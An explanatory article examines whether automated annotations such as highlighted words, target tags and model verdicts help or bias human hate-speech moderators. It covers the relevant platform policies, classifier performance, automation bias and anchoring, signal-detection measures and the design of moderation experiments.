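# Do automated hate-speech annotations help or bias human moderators?

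## What moderators are shown and how it can help or mislead

Content moderation means checking online posts against a platform's rules and deciding whether to leave a post up, limit its reach, remove it or suspend the account. On large platforms, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) first scores each new comment, and human moderators see only a fraction of the total. In *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, human review starts with a model flagging posts that probably break the rules, and people then decide whether to act on them. People also rule on some user appeals against earlier decisions.

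Moderators' review tools often add annotations to a comment, such as coloured words, a tag naming the group under attack, or the model's answer with its reasons. Designers add these to make decisions faster and more accurate, but the annotations may also bias those decisions, because a moderator who has already seen the model's answer is no longer judging only the comment.

The human share of moderation work shrank during 2026. In March, Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would use more advanced AI systems in content enforcement over the next few years. By June, the company put the AI share of its content review at 50%, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Meta wanted to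 pass 90% for some formats by the end of the year. In November, Elton (2026) reported in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok was cutting human moderators too. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people will still write the policies, train and check the models, and make high-impact decisions, such as the final ruling on an appeal against a disabled account.

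Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta staff told the Guardian the company's AI systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay. Meta replied that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Those figures are averages over violating content, with no separate figure for hate speech. If the trend continues, the comments that still reach a person will probably be the harder ones, where a misleading annotation is also harder to spot.

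### What counts as hate speech

Platforms define hate speech more narrowly than most people do. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy defines the offence as a direct attack on people, rather than on concepts or institutions, on the basis of a protected characteristic. The protected characteristics are race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, caste, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious illness. Meta sorts attacks into two tiers. The more severe tier includes slurs, comparisons to vermin or disease, and allegations of serious crime. The other covers calls for exclusion, targeted cursing, expressions of disgust, and insults about character or intelligence.

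Here is an invented comment about an invented nationality:

> Ruritanians have moved in next door, so count your spoons. Sly lot.

The post contains no slur or threat, but it insinuates that people of one nationality steal. The second tier of Meta's hate-speech rules bars insults about character, including allegations of dishonesty and "basic criminality", so a moderator applying that rule would have good grounds to remove the post.

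If the new neighbour is the finance minister and the comment ends "Sly man," the hateful-conduct rule no longer applies, because the comment doesn't attack anyone for a protected characteristic. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy still applies, and it treats national and state officials, and candidates for those offices, as public figures. Meta protects private individuals (and some minors in the public eye) from negative claims about their character, but it doesn't protect ministers from them. It also allows animal comparisons about ministers that it bars for private adults. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says the company makes this distinction because it wants open discussion of people in the news.

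Other targets have partial protection. Meta protects migrants, as migrants, only from first-tier attacks, so the spoons comment about "migrants" would probably stay up. The speaker's purpose also matters. Meta allows people to repeat hateful words to condemn or report them, and to use slurs about themselves, if the intention is clear. A moderator therefore has to work out who the target is and what the writer is doing to them, because the rude words alone rarely decide the case.

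### Why detection alone falls short

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (April 2026, since revised) tested how well software could moderate without people. They drew samples totalling 540,000 tweets in eight languages from all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time. "Offensive" meant abusive or profane without attacking a protected group, which Twitter permitted. About 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and 80% of those were still online five months later.

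The researchers then ran publicly available classifiers over the same tweets. A model's precision is the share of its flagged tweets that are hateful, and its recall is the share of all hateful tweets that it flags. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises recall but usually lowers precision. The researchers summarised this trade-off with average precision. They ranked the tweets from highest score to lowest, calculated the precision at each hateful tweet, and averaged those values. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives roughly the proportion of hateful tweets in the sample.

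The best classifier reached 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish. The labellers found only 58 hateful tweets among 30,000 in English, so a random ordering would have scored about 0.002. The classifier did much better than that, but 0.11 is still far too low for automatic removal. At any threshold, the platform would either delete a great deal of acceptable speech or miss much of the hate. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model since surpassed, also reached high recall only at very low precision.

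Many of the errors involve the distinctions of target and purpose that the policies depend on. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% on average were offensive but not hateful. Many other false alarms quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, or would have been hateful only in another context.

The study is limited evidence about platforms today because its tweets date from 2022, it covers only text, and outsiders cannot run the same test on platforms' proprietary classifiers. It does, however, correct the overly favorable results from standard academic test sets. *HateDay* (2024), an earlier paper from the same project, showed that these test sets substantially overstate how well detection models perform on real social media.

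The classifiers did much better at ranking tweets for human review. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Of 100,000 tweets, roughly 290 would be hateful, and about 145 of those would be among the 3,200 with the highest scores. A moderator reviewing those 3,200 would find about one hateful tweet in every 22.

Tonneau and colleagues went on to simulate such a queue. If a language has $M$ moderators, each reading $r$ tweets an hour for $h$ hours, and $k$ of them must read every tweet, the team gets through

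$$N = \frac{M \times r \times h}{k}$$

tweets a day. The baseline was 100 tweets an hour, eight hours and three readers per tweet, which comes to about 267 finished tweets per moderator per day. The simulation put tweets with a high hate score and a lot of early engagement (likes, replies and shares) at the front. With the moderator numbers that the company reported for late 2023, scaled down to the share of their work that concerns hate speech, the pipeline prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over the six languages with staffing figures. English, French and German gained noticeably; Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese gained almost nothing. Preventing 80% across all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue.

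The model assumes that moderators remove every hateful tweet they read, but real moderators will miss some. Even the study's trained labellers agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. If moderators caught four in five of the hateful tweets they read, and their misses were unrelated to engagement, the 24.5% would fall to just under 20%. Working faster would reduce the number of moderators needed for the 80% target, to about 14,400 at 150 tweets an hour, a third fewer. An annotation could easily make moderators faster but less accurate, or the reverse.

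### One comment, five annotations

The table shows the Ruritanian comment as five different tools might present it. The score and the wording are invented.

| Annotation | What the moderator sees |
|---|---|
| Offensive-word highlight | Ruritanians have moved in next door, so count your spoons. **Sly** lot. |
| Target tag | "Ruritanians": nationality |
| Intent tag | "count your spoons": alleges dishonesty |
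| Model verdict | Hateful, 71% |
| Written explanation | Advising people to count their spoons implies that Ruritanians steal. This is an insult about character aimed at a nationality. |

The crudest way to highlight offensive words is to match the comment against a list of rude words. A less crude way uses a classifier's score. The tool deletes each word in turn, scores the comment again, and colours the words whose deletion lowers the score most. For example, if deleting "sly" lowers the score from 0.71 to 0.40 but deleting "spoons" lowers it only to 0.66, the tool colours "sly". Developers can also train a model on comments in which people have underlined the abusive words.

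Target tags and intent tags come from classifiers with more categories, or from a language model that chooses from a list. The target list can follow the platform's protected characteristics, ideally with an entry for public figures. The intent list can follow the kinds of attack that the policy names. Tonneau and colleagues included such a list in their prompt for GPT-5.1: threats, dehumanisation, support for hateful entities, derogation and animosity. They asked the model only for a one or a zero, but a tool could also have it identify which item applied.

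A model verdict is usually a score between 0 and 1 that the tool compares with a threshold. If the tool shows 0.71 as "71%", moderators may read it as the probability that the comment is hateful. That is correct only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 71 of every 100 comments with this score are hateful. Classifiers are not calibrated by default, and one tuned on a test set full of hate can give scores that are far too high on a platform where hate is rare. A language model that answers only yes or no, as GPT-5.1 did here, gives no probability.

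A tool can produce the written explanation by filling in a template from the target and intent tags, or by having a language model compose a few sentences. The language model's text reads better, but the model can write an equally fluent explanation for a wrong verdict, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced the verdict. Templates mostly avoid this risk.

### How annotations might help

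A moderator who reviews 100 tweets an hour has 36 seconds for each, so highlights may help most simply by drawing attention to the part of a comment that matters most. This would make little difference for a comment of a dozen words, but it could make a large one for a long rant with one abusive sentence near the end. If highlights work this way, their benefit should grow with the length of the comment.

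Tags might help in a different way, by helping moderators find the relevant rule faster. "Nationality" points to the hateful-conduct policy and "public figure" to the bullying policy, while "alleges dishonesty" narrows the search to a single clause. The main gain should then be fewer wrongful removals, because a correct target tag would show that the many offensive tweets at the top of the ranking don't break the rules.

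Explanations could help moderators by stating what a comment only implies. A moderator who doesn't know the joke about counting the spoons after a guest leaves may see nothing wrong with the Ruritanian comment, and a one-sentence explanation would make the insult clear. If so, explanations should raise moderators' recall on veiled comments but have almost no effect on open slurs, which need no explanation.

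### How annotations might mislead

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgments to shift toward the first answer or cue they see. Suppose a moderator who saw no score would put the chance that the spoons comment breaks the rules at 40%. After first reading "71%", the same moderator might settle on 60%. Anchoring can work in either direction, so a low score on a hateful comment should make moderators more likely to leave it up. The effect does not depend on trusting the source.

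Automated annotations can mislead moderators through automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Much of the early research on this bias concerned pilots and their cockpit aids. People may follow a wrong instruction, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. These errors can become more likely when an aid is nearly always right, because people stop checking it. In moderation, the model that flagged a comment often also supplies the verdict, so a moderator who treats the verdict as a second opinion counts the same evidence twice.

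Anchoring and automation bias are easy to confuse because both leave a moderator agreeing with a wrong annotation, which experimenters measure as over-reliance. One way to separate them is to show every moderator the same verdict but tell half of them that it came from a colleague. Anchoring should affect both groups, so an effect that appears only among moderators who think the verdict came from a machine looks more like automation bias.

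Highlights may lead moderators to read the coloured words and skim the rest, and experiments with highlighted text have found that readers miss things. With "sly" highlighted, the Ruritanian comment looks like a mild insult, even though the plain text beside it contains an accusation of theft. Skimming could also cause a wrongful removal. In "My teacher called us a sly lot and nobody objected", the highlight falls on words that the writer is complaining about. Classifiers already make mistakes with quoted abuse, so highlights based on their scores will tend to mark the wrong words in the comments that moderators most need to read in full.

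When most comments in a queue have some coloured marks, a comment without any may look as if the software has cleared it. Yet if "Sly lot" were removed from the example, a list of rude words would find nothing, even though the insinuation would remain. Unmarked comments do reach moderators, often because a user has reported them. Meta says it relies on reports for bullying and harassment partly because software has more trouble detecting such personal behaviour.

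Moderators might also learn to ignore the annotations altogether. If every tweet in the top 3.2% of scores were labelled "hateful", the label would be wrong about 21 times in 22. Most moderators would soon stop heeding it, even when it was right.

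## How to measure help and bias

Skimming, anchoring and ignored labels would each affect moderators' decisions differently, and a single score can hide all three effects. For example, an annotation that makes moderators delete more comments can reduce missed hate while increasing wrongful removals. Researchers therefore need to compare moderators who saw the annotation with those who didn't on several measures.

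### Accuracy, recall, false positives and time

Suppose moderators judge 50 hateful and 50 acceptable comments in the unaided condition, where they see only the original text. They remove 35 of the hateful comments and 10 of the acceptable ones.

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the reference label, the answer the researchers treat as correct. Here it is 75%, because the moderators made 35 correct removals and 40 correct approvals. Their recall is the share of hateful comments they remove, which is 70% here. Their false-positive rate is the share of acceptable comments they remove, which is 20%.

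Accuracy depends heavily on the share of comments that break the rules. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) imitated a queue of flagged posts by giving professional moderators a set of posts, nine in ten of which broke the rules. A moderator who removed every post unread would have been 90% accurate. In a queue where one comment in 22 is hateful, the rate that Tonneau and colleagues' Twitter figures imply, a moderator who approved everything would be 95% accurate.

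Recall and the false-positive rate avoid this problem, but both still depend on how hard the comments are to judge. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fairness On The Ground*, an account of work at Facebook, that easy posts like "Happy birthday!" lower the false-positive rate even when moderators' judgment hasn't improved. Researchers should therefore compare displays on the same comments, or on random samples from the same queue.

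Decision time is how many seconds a moderator takes to answer after a post appears, and it varies widely between moderators. Without annotations, the fastest of the 25 moderators in the study by Calabrese and colleagues averaged under 7 seconds a post and the slowest averaged 45. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model with a separate baseline for each moderator and an adjustment for post length, then tested whether adding the type of display improved the fit. They excluded the first 20 posts in each condition, when moderators were still getting used to the screen, and any time more than three standard deviations from that moderator's average. Saving time is only a benefit if recall doesn't fall and the false-positive rate doesn't rise, so a study should report all three together.

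### Judging better or just deleting more

An annotation can raise recall by helping moderators tell hateful comments from acceptable ones, or by making them more willing to remove comments in general. Signal detection theory separates these effects. Bakalar and colleagues applied it to people reviewing posts for bullying, and it works the same way for hate speech.

The theory assumes that a moderator reading a comment gathers some amount of evidence that it breaks the rules. Across acceptable comments, these amounts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Across hateful comments, they follow a curve of the same width with a higher mean, $d'$ ("dee-prime"). The moderator removes every comment whose evidence exceeds a threshold $t$. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, then

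$$\text{false-positive rate} = 1 - \Phi(t), \qquad \text{recall} = 1 - \Phi(t - d').$$

Researchers can observe both rates, so they can solve for the two hidden quantities:

$$t = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{false-positive rate}), \qquad d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{recall}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-positive rate}).$$

A larger $d'$ means the moderator separates the two kinds of comment better. A lower $t$ means the moderator removes more of both kinds. The table compares the unaided moderators with two invented displays.

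| | Recall | False-positive rate | $d'$ | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotation | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.84 |
| Display A | 86% | 39% | 1.37 | 0.29 |
| Display B | 86% | 20% | 1.92 | 0.84 |

Both displays raise recall by 16 points, but only display B makes moderators better at telling hateful comments from acceptable ones. Given a random hateful comment and a random acceptable one, unaided moderators would judge the hateful one worse 83% of the time. Display A leaves that figure unchanged, and display B raises it to 91%.

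Accuracy can easily hide this difference. On a test set where nine out of ten comments are hateful, display A would raise accuracy from 71% to about 84%, because deleting a comment from that set is usually correct. In the queue where one comment in 22 is hateful, it would lower accuracy from 80% to 62%.

Being readier to delete isn't always wrong, because a platform may think that missing hate is worse than removing an acceptable comment. Bakalar and colleagues give a formula for the trade-off that a threshold implies. If $\phi$ is the share of comments that are hateful, moderators are behaving as though one missed hateful comment were as bad as

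$$c = \frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{d'^2}{2} - t\,d'\right)$$

wrongful removals. With one hateful comment in 22, $c$ is about 17 for the unaided moderators and 36 for display A. A platform that had settled on a ratio of 10 would want its moderators to remove less than they already do, and display A would push them further the wrong way. The same calculation for each target group would show whether an annotation makes moderators stricter about comments on one group than on another.

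The best threshold also depends on how the model labels the comment. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, a 2023 paper on people aided by classifiers, the best strategy is to use two thresholds, one for each label. When the label is "hateful", a moderator should need less evidence from the text to remove the comment, because the label is itself evidence. A shift towards the model is therefore a bias only if it is larger than the label justifies. The justified shift is very small if the same model selected the comments for the moderator's queue.

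The theory's two bell curves fit badly if a queue contains obvious abuse, obvious chat and a separate group of ambiguous comments. A low $d'$ could mean either that the comments were difficult or that the moderators were rushing. The formulas also fail when a moderator removes all or none of the comments of one kind, because $\Phi^{-1}$ is then infinite. A common correction, which appears in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number of comments removed and 1 to the total, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11.

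### When accuracy rises but moderators miss more model errors

Suppose the tool adds a model verdict to each of the same 100 comments, and 80 of the verdicts are right. The table groups the correct decisions by whether the model was right.

| | Correct where the model is right (80) | Correct where the model is wrong (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided moderators | 64 | 11 | 75 |
| Moderators with annotations | 72 | 6 | 78 |
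| Model alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |

With the annotations, the moderators' accuracy rises by three points, but they correctly judge only 6 of the 20 comments the model gets wrong, down from 11 without help. They are also less accurate than the model alone. Reporting only the rise in accuracy would make the annotations look like a success.

Agreement with the model is the share of a moderator's decisions that match the model's. Each comment has only two possible answers, so when both are wrong, they agree. Counting these shared mistakes, agreement rises from 73% (64 shared right answers and 9 shared wrong ones) to 86% (72 and 14). You can't tell from agreement alone whether the change was good, because it counts right and wrong answers alike.

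Over-reliance is the share of wrong annotations that moderators follow, here 14 of 20, or 70%. Under-reliance is the share of right annotations that they reject, here 8 of 80, or 10%. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two fractions for people checking AI-extracted figures, but calls over-reliance "undercorrection" and under-reliance "overcorrection". Studies often report only one of the two. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance. Many also asked people how much they trusted the system, but those ratings don't measure whether people followed it when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong.

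The 70% overstates the annotations' effect. Unaided moderators also gave the model's wrong answer on 9 of the 20 comments, or 45%, so the annotations account for the difference of 25 percentage points. People and models often misread the same sarcasm or unfamiliar slang. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that agreement alone doesn't distinguish such shared mistakes from reliance.

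Signal detection theory can also measure how well people spot a model's mistakes, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it for people who oversee AI. The signal is now a wrong verdict rather than a hateful comment. Unaided moderators disagreed with 55% of the wrong verdicts and 20% of the right ones, which gives a $d'$ of 0.97. With annotations, they disagreed with 30% and 10%, and $d'$ falls to 0.76. They became less inclined to contradict the model and worse at telling its wrong verdicts from its right ones.

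Another way to isolate the annotation's effect is to have each moderator judge the bare comment, then show them the annotation and let them revise their answer. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step method in 20 of their 22 experiments. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the usual measures. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the system's answer when they were wrong at first and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps a right answer when the system's advice is wrong.

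If the figures in the table came from a two-step study in which moderators changed only answers that conflicted with the model's verdict, they would have switched in 13 of 27 disagreements. The model was right in 16 of the disagreements, and moderators would have switched in 8 of those, for a relative AI reliance of 50%. Moderators were initially right in the other 11 and would have kept their answer in 6, for a relative self-reliance of 55%.

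The two-step method shows which moderators changed which answers, but it differs from normal moderation. Most tools show the annotation along with the comment, while here moderators commit to an answer first and may then defend it. The method also can't measure time saved, because everyone has to read the comment unaided first. It suits verdicts better than highlights, which are supposed to guide the first reading.

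For highlights and tags, researchers must also decide what counts as a wrong annotation. A tag can name the wrong group on a comment that is still hateful, and a written explanation can give a bad reason for a correct verdict. A moderator who removes the comment has then made the right decision after seeing a faulty annotation. Researchers can identify these cases if they score the annotation and the final decision separately, but not from the accuracy of the decisions alone.

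### The break-even point

The worked example also shows how accurate a model has to be before its annotations help. Let $a$ be the share of comments on which the model is right. Where it is right, the annotations raise moderators' accuracy by $g$, the gain. Where it is wrong, they lower it by $l$, the loss. The overall change is

$$\Delta = a\,g - (1-a)\,l,$$

which is positive only if

$$a > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

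In the example, moderators went from 64 to 72 correct on the 80 comments the model got right, so $g = 0.10$. On the 20 it got wrong, they went from 11 to 6 correct, so $l = 0.25$. The break-even point is a model accuracy of $0.25/0.35$, or about 71%. With a model that is right 80% of the time, moderators' accuracy rises by three points, as in the table. If the model were right on only 65% of comments, the same $g$ and $l$ would lower moderators' accuracy by just over two points.

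The relevant $a$ is the model's accuracy on comments that reach moderators. If software settles the clear cases automatically, a model that is right on 95% of all comments could easily be right on only 65% of those left for moderators. $a$ therefore has to be measured on comments from the live queue.

The rule also assumes that $g$ and $l$ stay the same as the model changes, but they may not, because automation bias can grow as a model's errors become rarer. A better model would then raise both $a$ and $l$, and the gain would be smaller than the formula predicts. Measuring $g$ and $l$ again after a major model update is therefore safer than reusing the old values.

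### Why the model alone is a necessary benchmark

Many experiments only compare people who have annotations with people who don't. In the worked example, people score 78 with annotations and 75 without them, but the platform could have got 80 by using the verdicts directly.

This pattern is common outside moderation too. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. That gap was 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as moderators do.

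The outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tests that shared the same set-up, two of which had clearly opposite results. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people 55%, and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people reached 81% and the two together 90%. One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. Showing an explanation or a confidence score made no significant difference on average.

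The experiments varied enormously and used AI systems that are now old, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular moderation tool will perform. The 0.64 may also be too high, because there were signs that researchers had published favourable comparisons with people alone more readily than unfavourable ones. The dependence on relative skill is probably the more useful finding for a platform. If Meta's newer systems make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, as the company says, then showing reviewers the systems' verdicts and letting them make the final decision may well give worse results than using the verdicts alone.

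The worked example shows how narrow the useful range can be. Let $u$ be the share of right verdicts that moderators reject and $v$ the share of wrong verdicts that they overrule. Moderators with annotations beat the model alone only if

$$a < \frac{v}{u+v}.$$

Here $u$ is 0.10 and $v$ is 0.30, so moderators with annotations beat the model only if it is right less than 75% of the time. The annotations help moderators only if the model is right more than 71% of the time. Between those figures, moderators with annotations do better than either the model or moderators alone, but never by more than 0.7 of a percentage point. If the moderators had still caught 11 of the model's 20 errors when they saw the annotations, their total would have been 83, three more than the model's. A display can therefore improve accuracy more by helping moderators catch the model's errors than by persuading them to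 agree with it.

A platform may still have good reasons to keep a person in charge when the model scores higher. Policy or law may require a human to decide appeals, and some mistakes are far worse than others. Moderators working without the model are then a reasonable baseline, but the model's own score shows how much accuracy the platform loses by keeping a person in charge.

### What to compare with what

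An experiment needs a comparison condition in which moderators judge the same comments without annotations, with the same instructions, pay and time limits. Comparing moderators' records before and after a tool's launch gives much weaker evidence, because the queue, the rules and the staff also change. If the instructions in one condition mention that software flagged the comment, the instructions in the other should too, or the experiment will partly measure the effect of mentioning it.

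Comparing highlighted comments with plain text can show whether highlights change moderators' decisions, but not why. Highlights might help by marking the right words, or colour alone might make a comment look suspicious. Random highlights can separate these explanations, as in a 2025 experiment on tagging. One group sees the real highlights, another sees the same amount of colour on randomly chosen words, and a third sees plain text. If both kinds of highlight raise removals equally, the choice of words makes no difference. The plain-text group is still needed to judge whether highlights are worth having, because random colour can mislead people, and real highlights that beat random ones may still be worse than none.

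#### Planted errors

A small study of an accurate model may include too few errors to measure over-reliance well. If the model is right 95% of the time and each person judges 40 comments, each person sees about two wrong annotations. Researchers can plant errors or select more comments on which the model really failed. *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) used the second method, balancing its sample so that the model was right about half the time.

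Adding errors to the sample changes the measured effect of annotations on overall accuracy. If moderators behave as in the worked example, annotations lower their accuracy from 67.5% to 60% when the model is right half the time, but raise it when the model is right 80% of the time. Reporting results separately for right and wrong annotations, then combining them using the model's accuracy in the real queue, corrects for this. The result is still approximate, because people who see an error in every second comment soon become suspicious of the annotations.

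The kind of errors a study plants matters as much as how many it plants. Beck and colleagues asked people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company emissions reports. People caught 82% of the planted spelling mistakes and invented numbers, and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the mistakes that required understanding the task's rules. A moderation study full of absurd highlights would likewise make people look more vigilant than they are. Planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, such as a highlight on quoted abuse or a nationality tag on a comment about a minister.

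Calabrese and colleagues took this approach with tagged posts. Some acceptable posts in their dataset quoted an insult to reject it, and a tag marked the rejection. The researchers could create an error by deleting that tag, so that the post looked like a plain attack. In other posts, they added a false tag for a target or a threat. They used simple grammatical rules to keep the false tags plausible, then edited them by hand.

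#### Marks on acceptable comments

If only hateful comments are annotated, moderators can learn to remove any annotated comment without reading it. The experiment would then measure how quickly they learn this shortcut. It therefore needs to include some acceptable comments with annotations and some hateful ones without.

Moderators can also tell whether a comment is hateful from the quality of its annotation if every acceptable comment has a poor annotation and every hateful one has a good one. Calabrese and colleagues avoided this by also giving wrong explanations to some hateful posts. Acceptable posts with false tags made up 10% of their set, and hateful posts with wrong explanations made up another 10%.

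#### Different people or the same people

In a between-person design, each moderator works in only one condition, so nobody can carry a habit from one display to the next, but chance differences between the groups add noise. In a within-person design, everyone works in every condition and serves as their own comparison. This removes much of the variation caused by differences in moderators' speed and strictness, so the study needs fewer people.

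In within-person designs, the order of conditions can affect the results because people speed up with practice, get tired, and remember comments they have seen before. Calabrese and colleagues gave each moderator three different blocks of 800 posts and rotated both the blocks and the order of the displays. Some order effects remained. Every moderator who was slower with the tagged posts had started with them, and may have been slower because the dataset's language was unfamiliar at first. Without the rotation, this initial slowness could have been mistaken for an effect of the display.

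### How many moderators a study needs

Suppose researchers want to compare the average accuracy of two separate groups. The number of moderators needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the moderators' scores. The usual choice is a 5% risk of a false alarm ($\alpha = 0.05$, so the first $z$ is 1.96) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$ (the second $z$ is 0.84). The formula then becomes roughly $n = 16\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$.

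A study needs about 175 moderators in each group to detect the three-point rise in the worked example if scores vary between people by 10 points. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many. A finding of "no significant effect" on accuracy from a study with 20 people per group is therefore very weak evidence against changes of this size.

If the same people work in both conditions, the total needed is

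$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2\,(1-\rho)}{\delta^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's scores in the two conditions. With a correlation of 0.6, 70 moderators are enough to detect the same three points.

Part of $\sigma$ comes from chance in which comments a person gets right. The score of someone with a true accuracy of 75% who judges 50 comments will vary by about 6 points from one set of 50 to another. Measurements of over-reliance are noisier because they use only the comments with wrong annotations. If each person saw ten planted errors and had a 70% chance of following each one, chance alone would give a spread of about 14 points.

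Researchers sometimes treat every decision as a separate observation, which makes a study look much larger than it is. A strict moderator is strict on many comments, so 100 moderators judging 50 comments each don't provide 5,000 independent observations. The standard correction divides the number of decisions by a design effect, $1 + (m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of decisions per person and $r$ is the correlation between decisions by the same person. Even if $r$ is 0.05, the 5,000 decisions provide only as much information as about 1,450 independent ones. Beck and colleagues estimated a design effect of 1.25 from earlier data on their task and concluded that they needed at least 2,750 people for an experiment with eight conditions. The comments are also a sample, and a study that uses only 20 of them can't represent a whole platform, however many moderators it has.

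### Where the right answers come from

All of these measures except agreement, the switch fraction and decision time depend on the reference labels. Researchers get these labels mainly from experts in a platform's policy or from a majority vote among ordinary readers.

Majority votes are easy to obtain, but they turn a split opinion into a single answer. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) studied 170 labellers and found that their hate-speech labels were related to individual differences such as age and personality. A different group could therefore have produced a different majority. This matters most for the comments people disagree about, which are the ones an annotation is meant to help with.

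Expert labels fit moderation better, since a moderator's job is to apply the policy. At Facebook, Bakalar and colleagues compared reviewers' decisions on a subset of posts with those of an expert in the written policy. The labels must follow the policy that the moderators use. Calabrese and colleagues took posts from a public dataset whose definition of hate speech didn't cover threats against unprotected groups. The platform banned such threats, so they had to review the "not hateful" posts by hand and relabel some as violations. They also acknowledge that they scored professional moderators against crowdworkers' labels. Some of the moderators' apparent mistakes may therefore have been errors in those labels.

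Faulty labels are especially harmful when researchers look for model errors. Suppose a model is right on 95% of comments, and 3% of the reference labels are wrong, independently of the model. Of 1,000 comments, the model and the label will disagree on about 77, and the model will be right on about 28 of those. More than a third of the apparent model errors are then label errors, and the study would label moderators over-reliant for correctly following the model on those comments. Carton and colleagues saw this risk and collected new opinions from 54 people on every selected comment.

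The people who supply the reference labels must not see the annotations being tested. Beck and colleagues warn that labellers who see the same suggestions may agree because of them, which makes the labels look more reliable than they are. If moderators' assisted decisions became the reference labels for the next study, a persuasive but faulty model would seem to improve even if it had not changed.

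High agreement among labellers isn't proof of good labels either, and low agreement statistics can mislead when hate is rare. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two labellers, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of comments on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each uses each label. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives an example with one hateful post in 100. One labeller finds it and the other marks everything acceptable. They agree on 99 posts, but chance would also produce 99% agreement, so kappa is 0. Reporting both figures, with the share of hateful comments, avoids confusion. In that project, which labelled posts from Myanmar, average agreement within pairs rose from 68.75% to 93% over four rounds with discussion in between. The discussions may have cleared up the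 rules, or the partners may simply have learned each other's preferences. An independent expert's check could help to tell which.

The most contested comments may have no label that every competent moderator would accept. Researchers can report those comments separately and ask a narrower question, such as whether the annotation pushed decisions in one direction. They can answer that question without a correct label for each comment by comparing the decisions with those of moderators who saw no annotation.

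### People change their minds without any help

Studies often report how closely labellers agree with each other, but rarely how consistent each labeller is over time. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), cited by Calabrese and colleagues, found that people who aren't professional moderators quite commonly change their judgement of a post's toxicity over time, even with no new information. They may be in a different mood, have just read something worse, or have been unsure the first time.

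This inconsistency can look exactly like the influence of an annotation. In the two-step version of the worked example, moderators switched to the model's answer on 13 of 27 disagreements. Suppose that people who judge the same comments again, without seeing an annotation, reverse 12% of their answers. About three of the 27 would then have changed anyway. Because there are only two possible answers, reversing an answer that disagreed with the model always produces the model's answer. A switch fraction of 12% would therefore mean that the annotation had no effect, even though every switch appeared to follow it.

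The 12% is invented, and each study needs to measure its own figure. The control group should judge the same comments twice, with the same delay and wording as the group that sees annotations, but see no annotation in between. The comments matter because people probably change their answers most often on borderline ones, which are also where people and models tend to disagree. The delay matters because someone asked again after ten seconds will remember the first answer and may repeat it to seem consistent, while someone asked a month later may have forgotten it. The wording matters because "Would you like to reconsider?" implies that the first answer was wrong.

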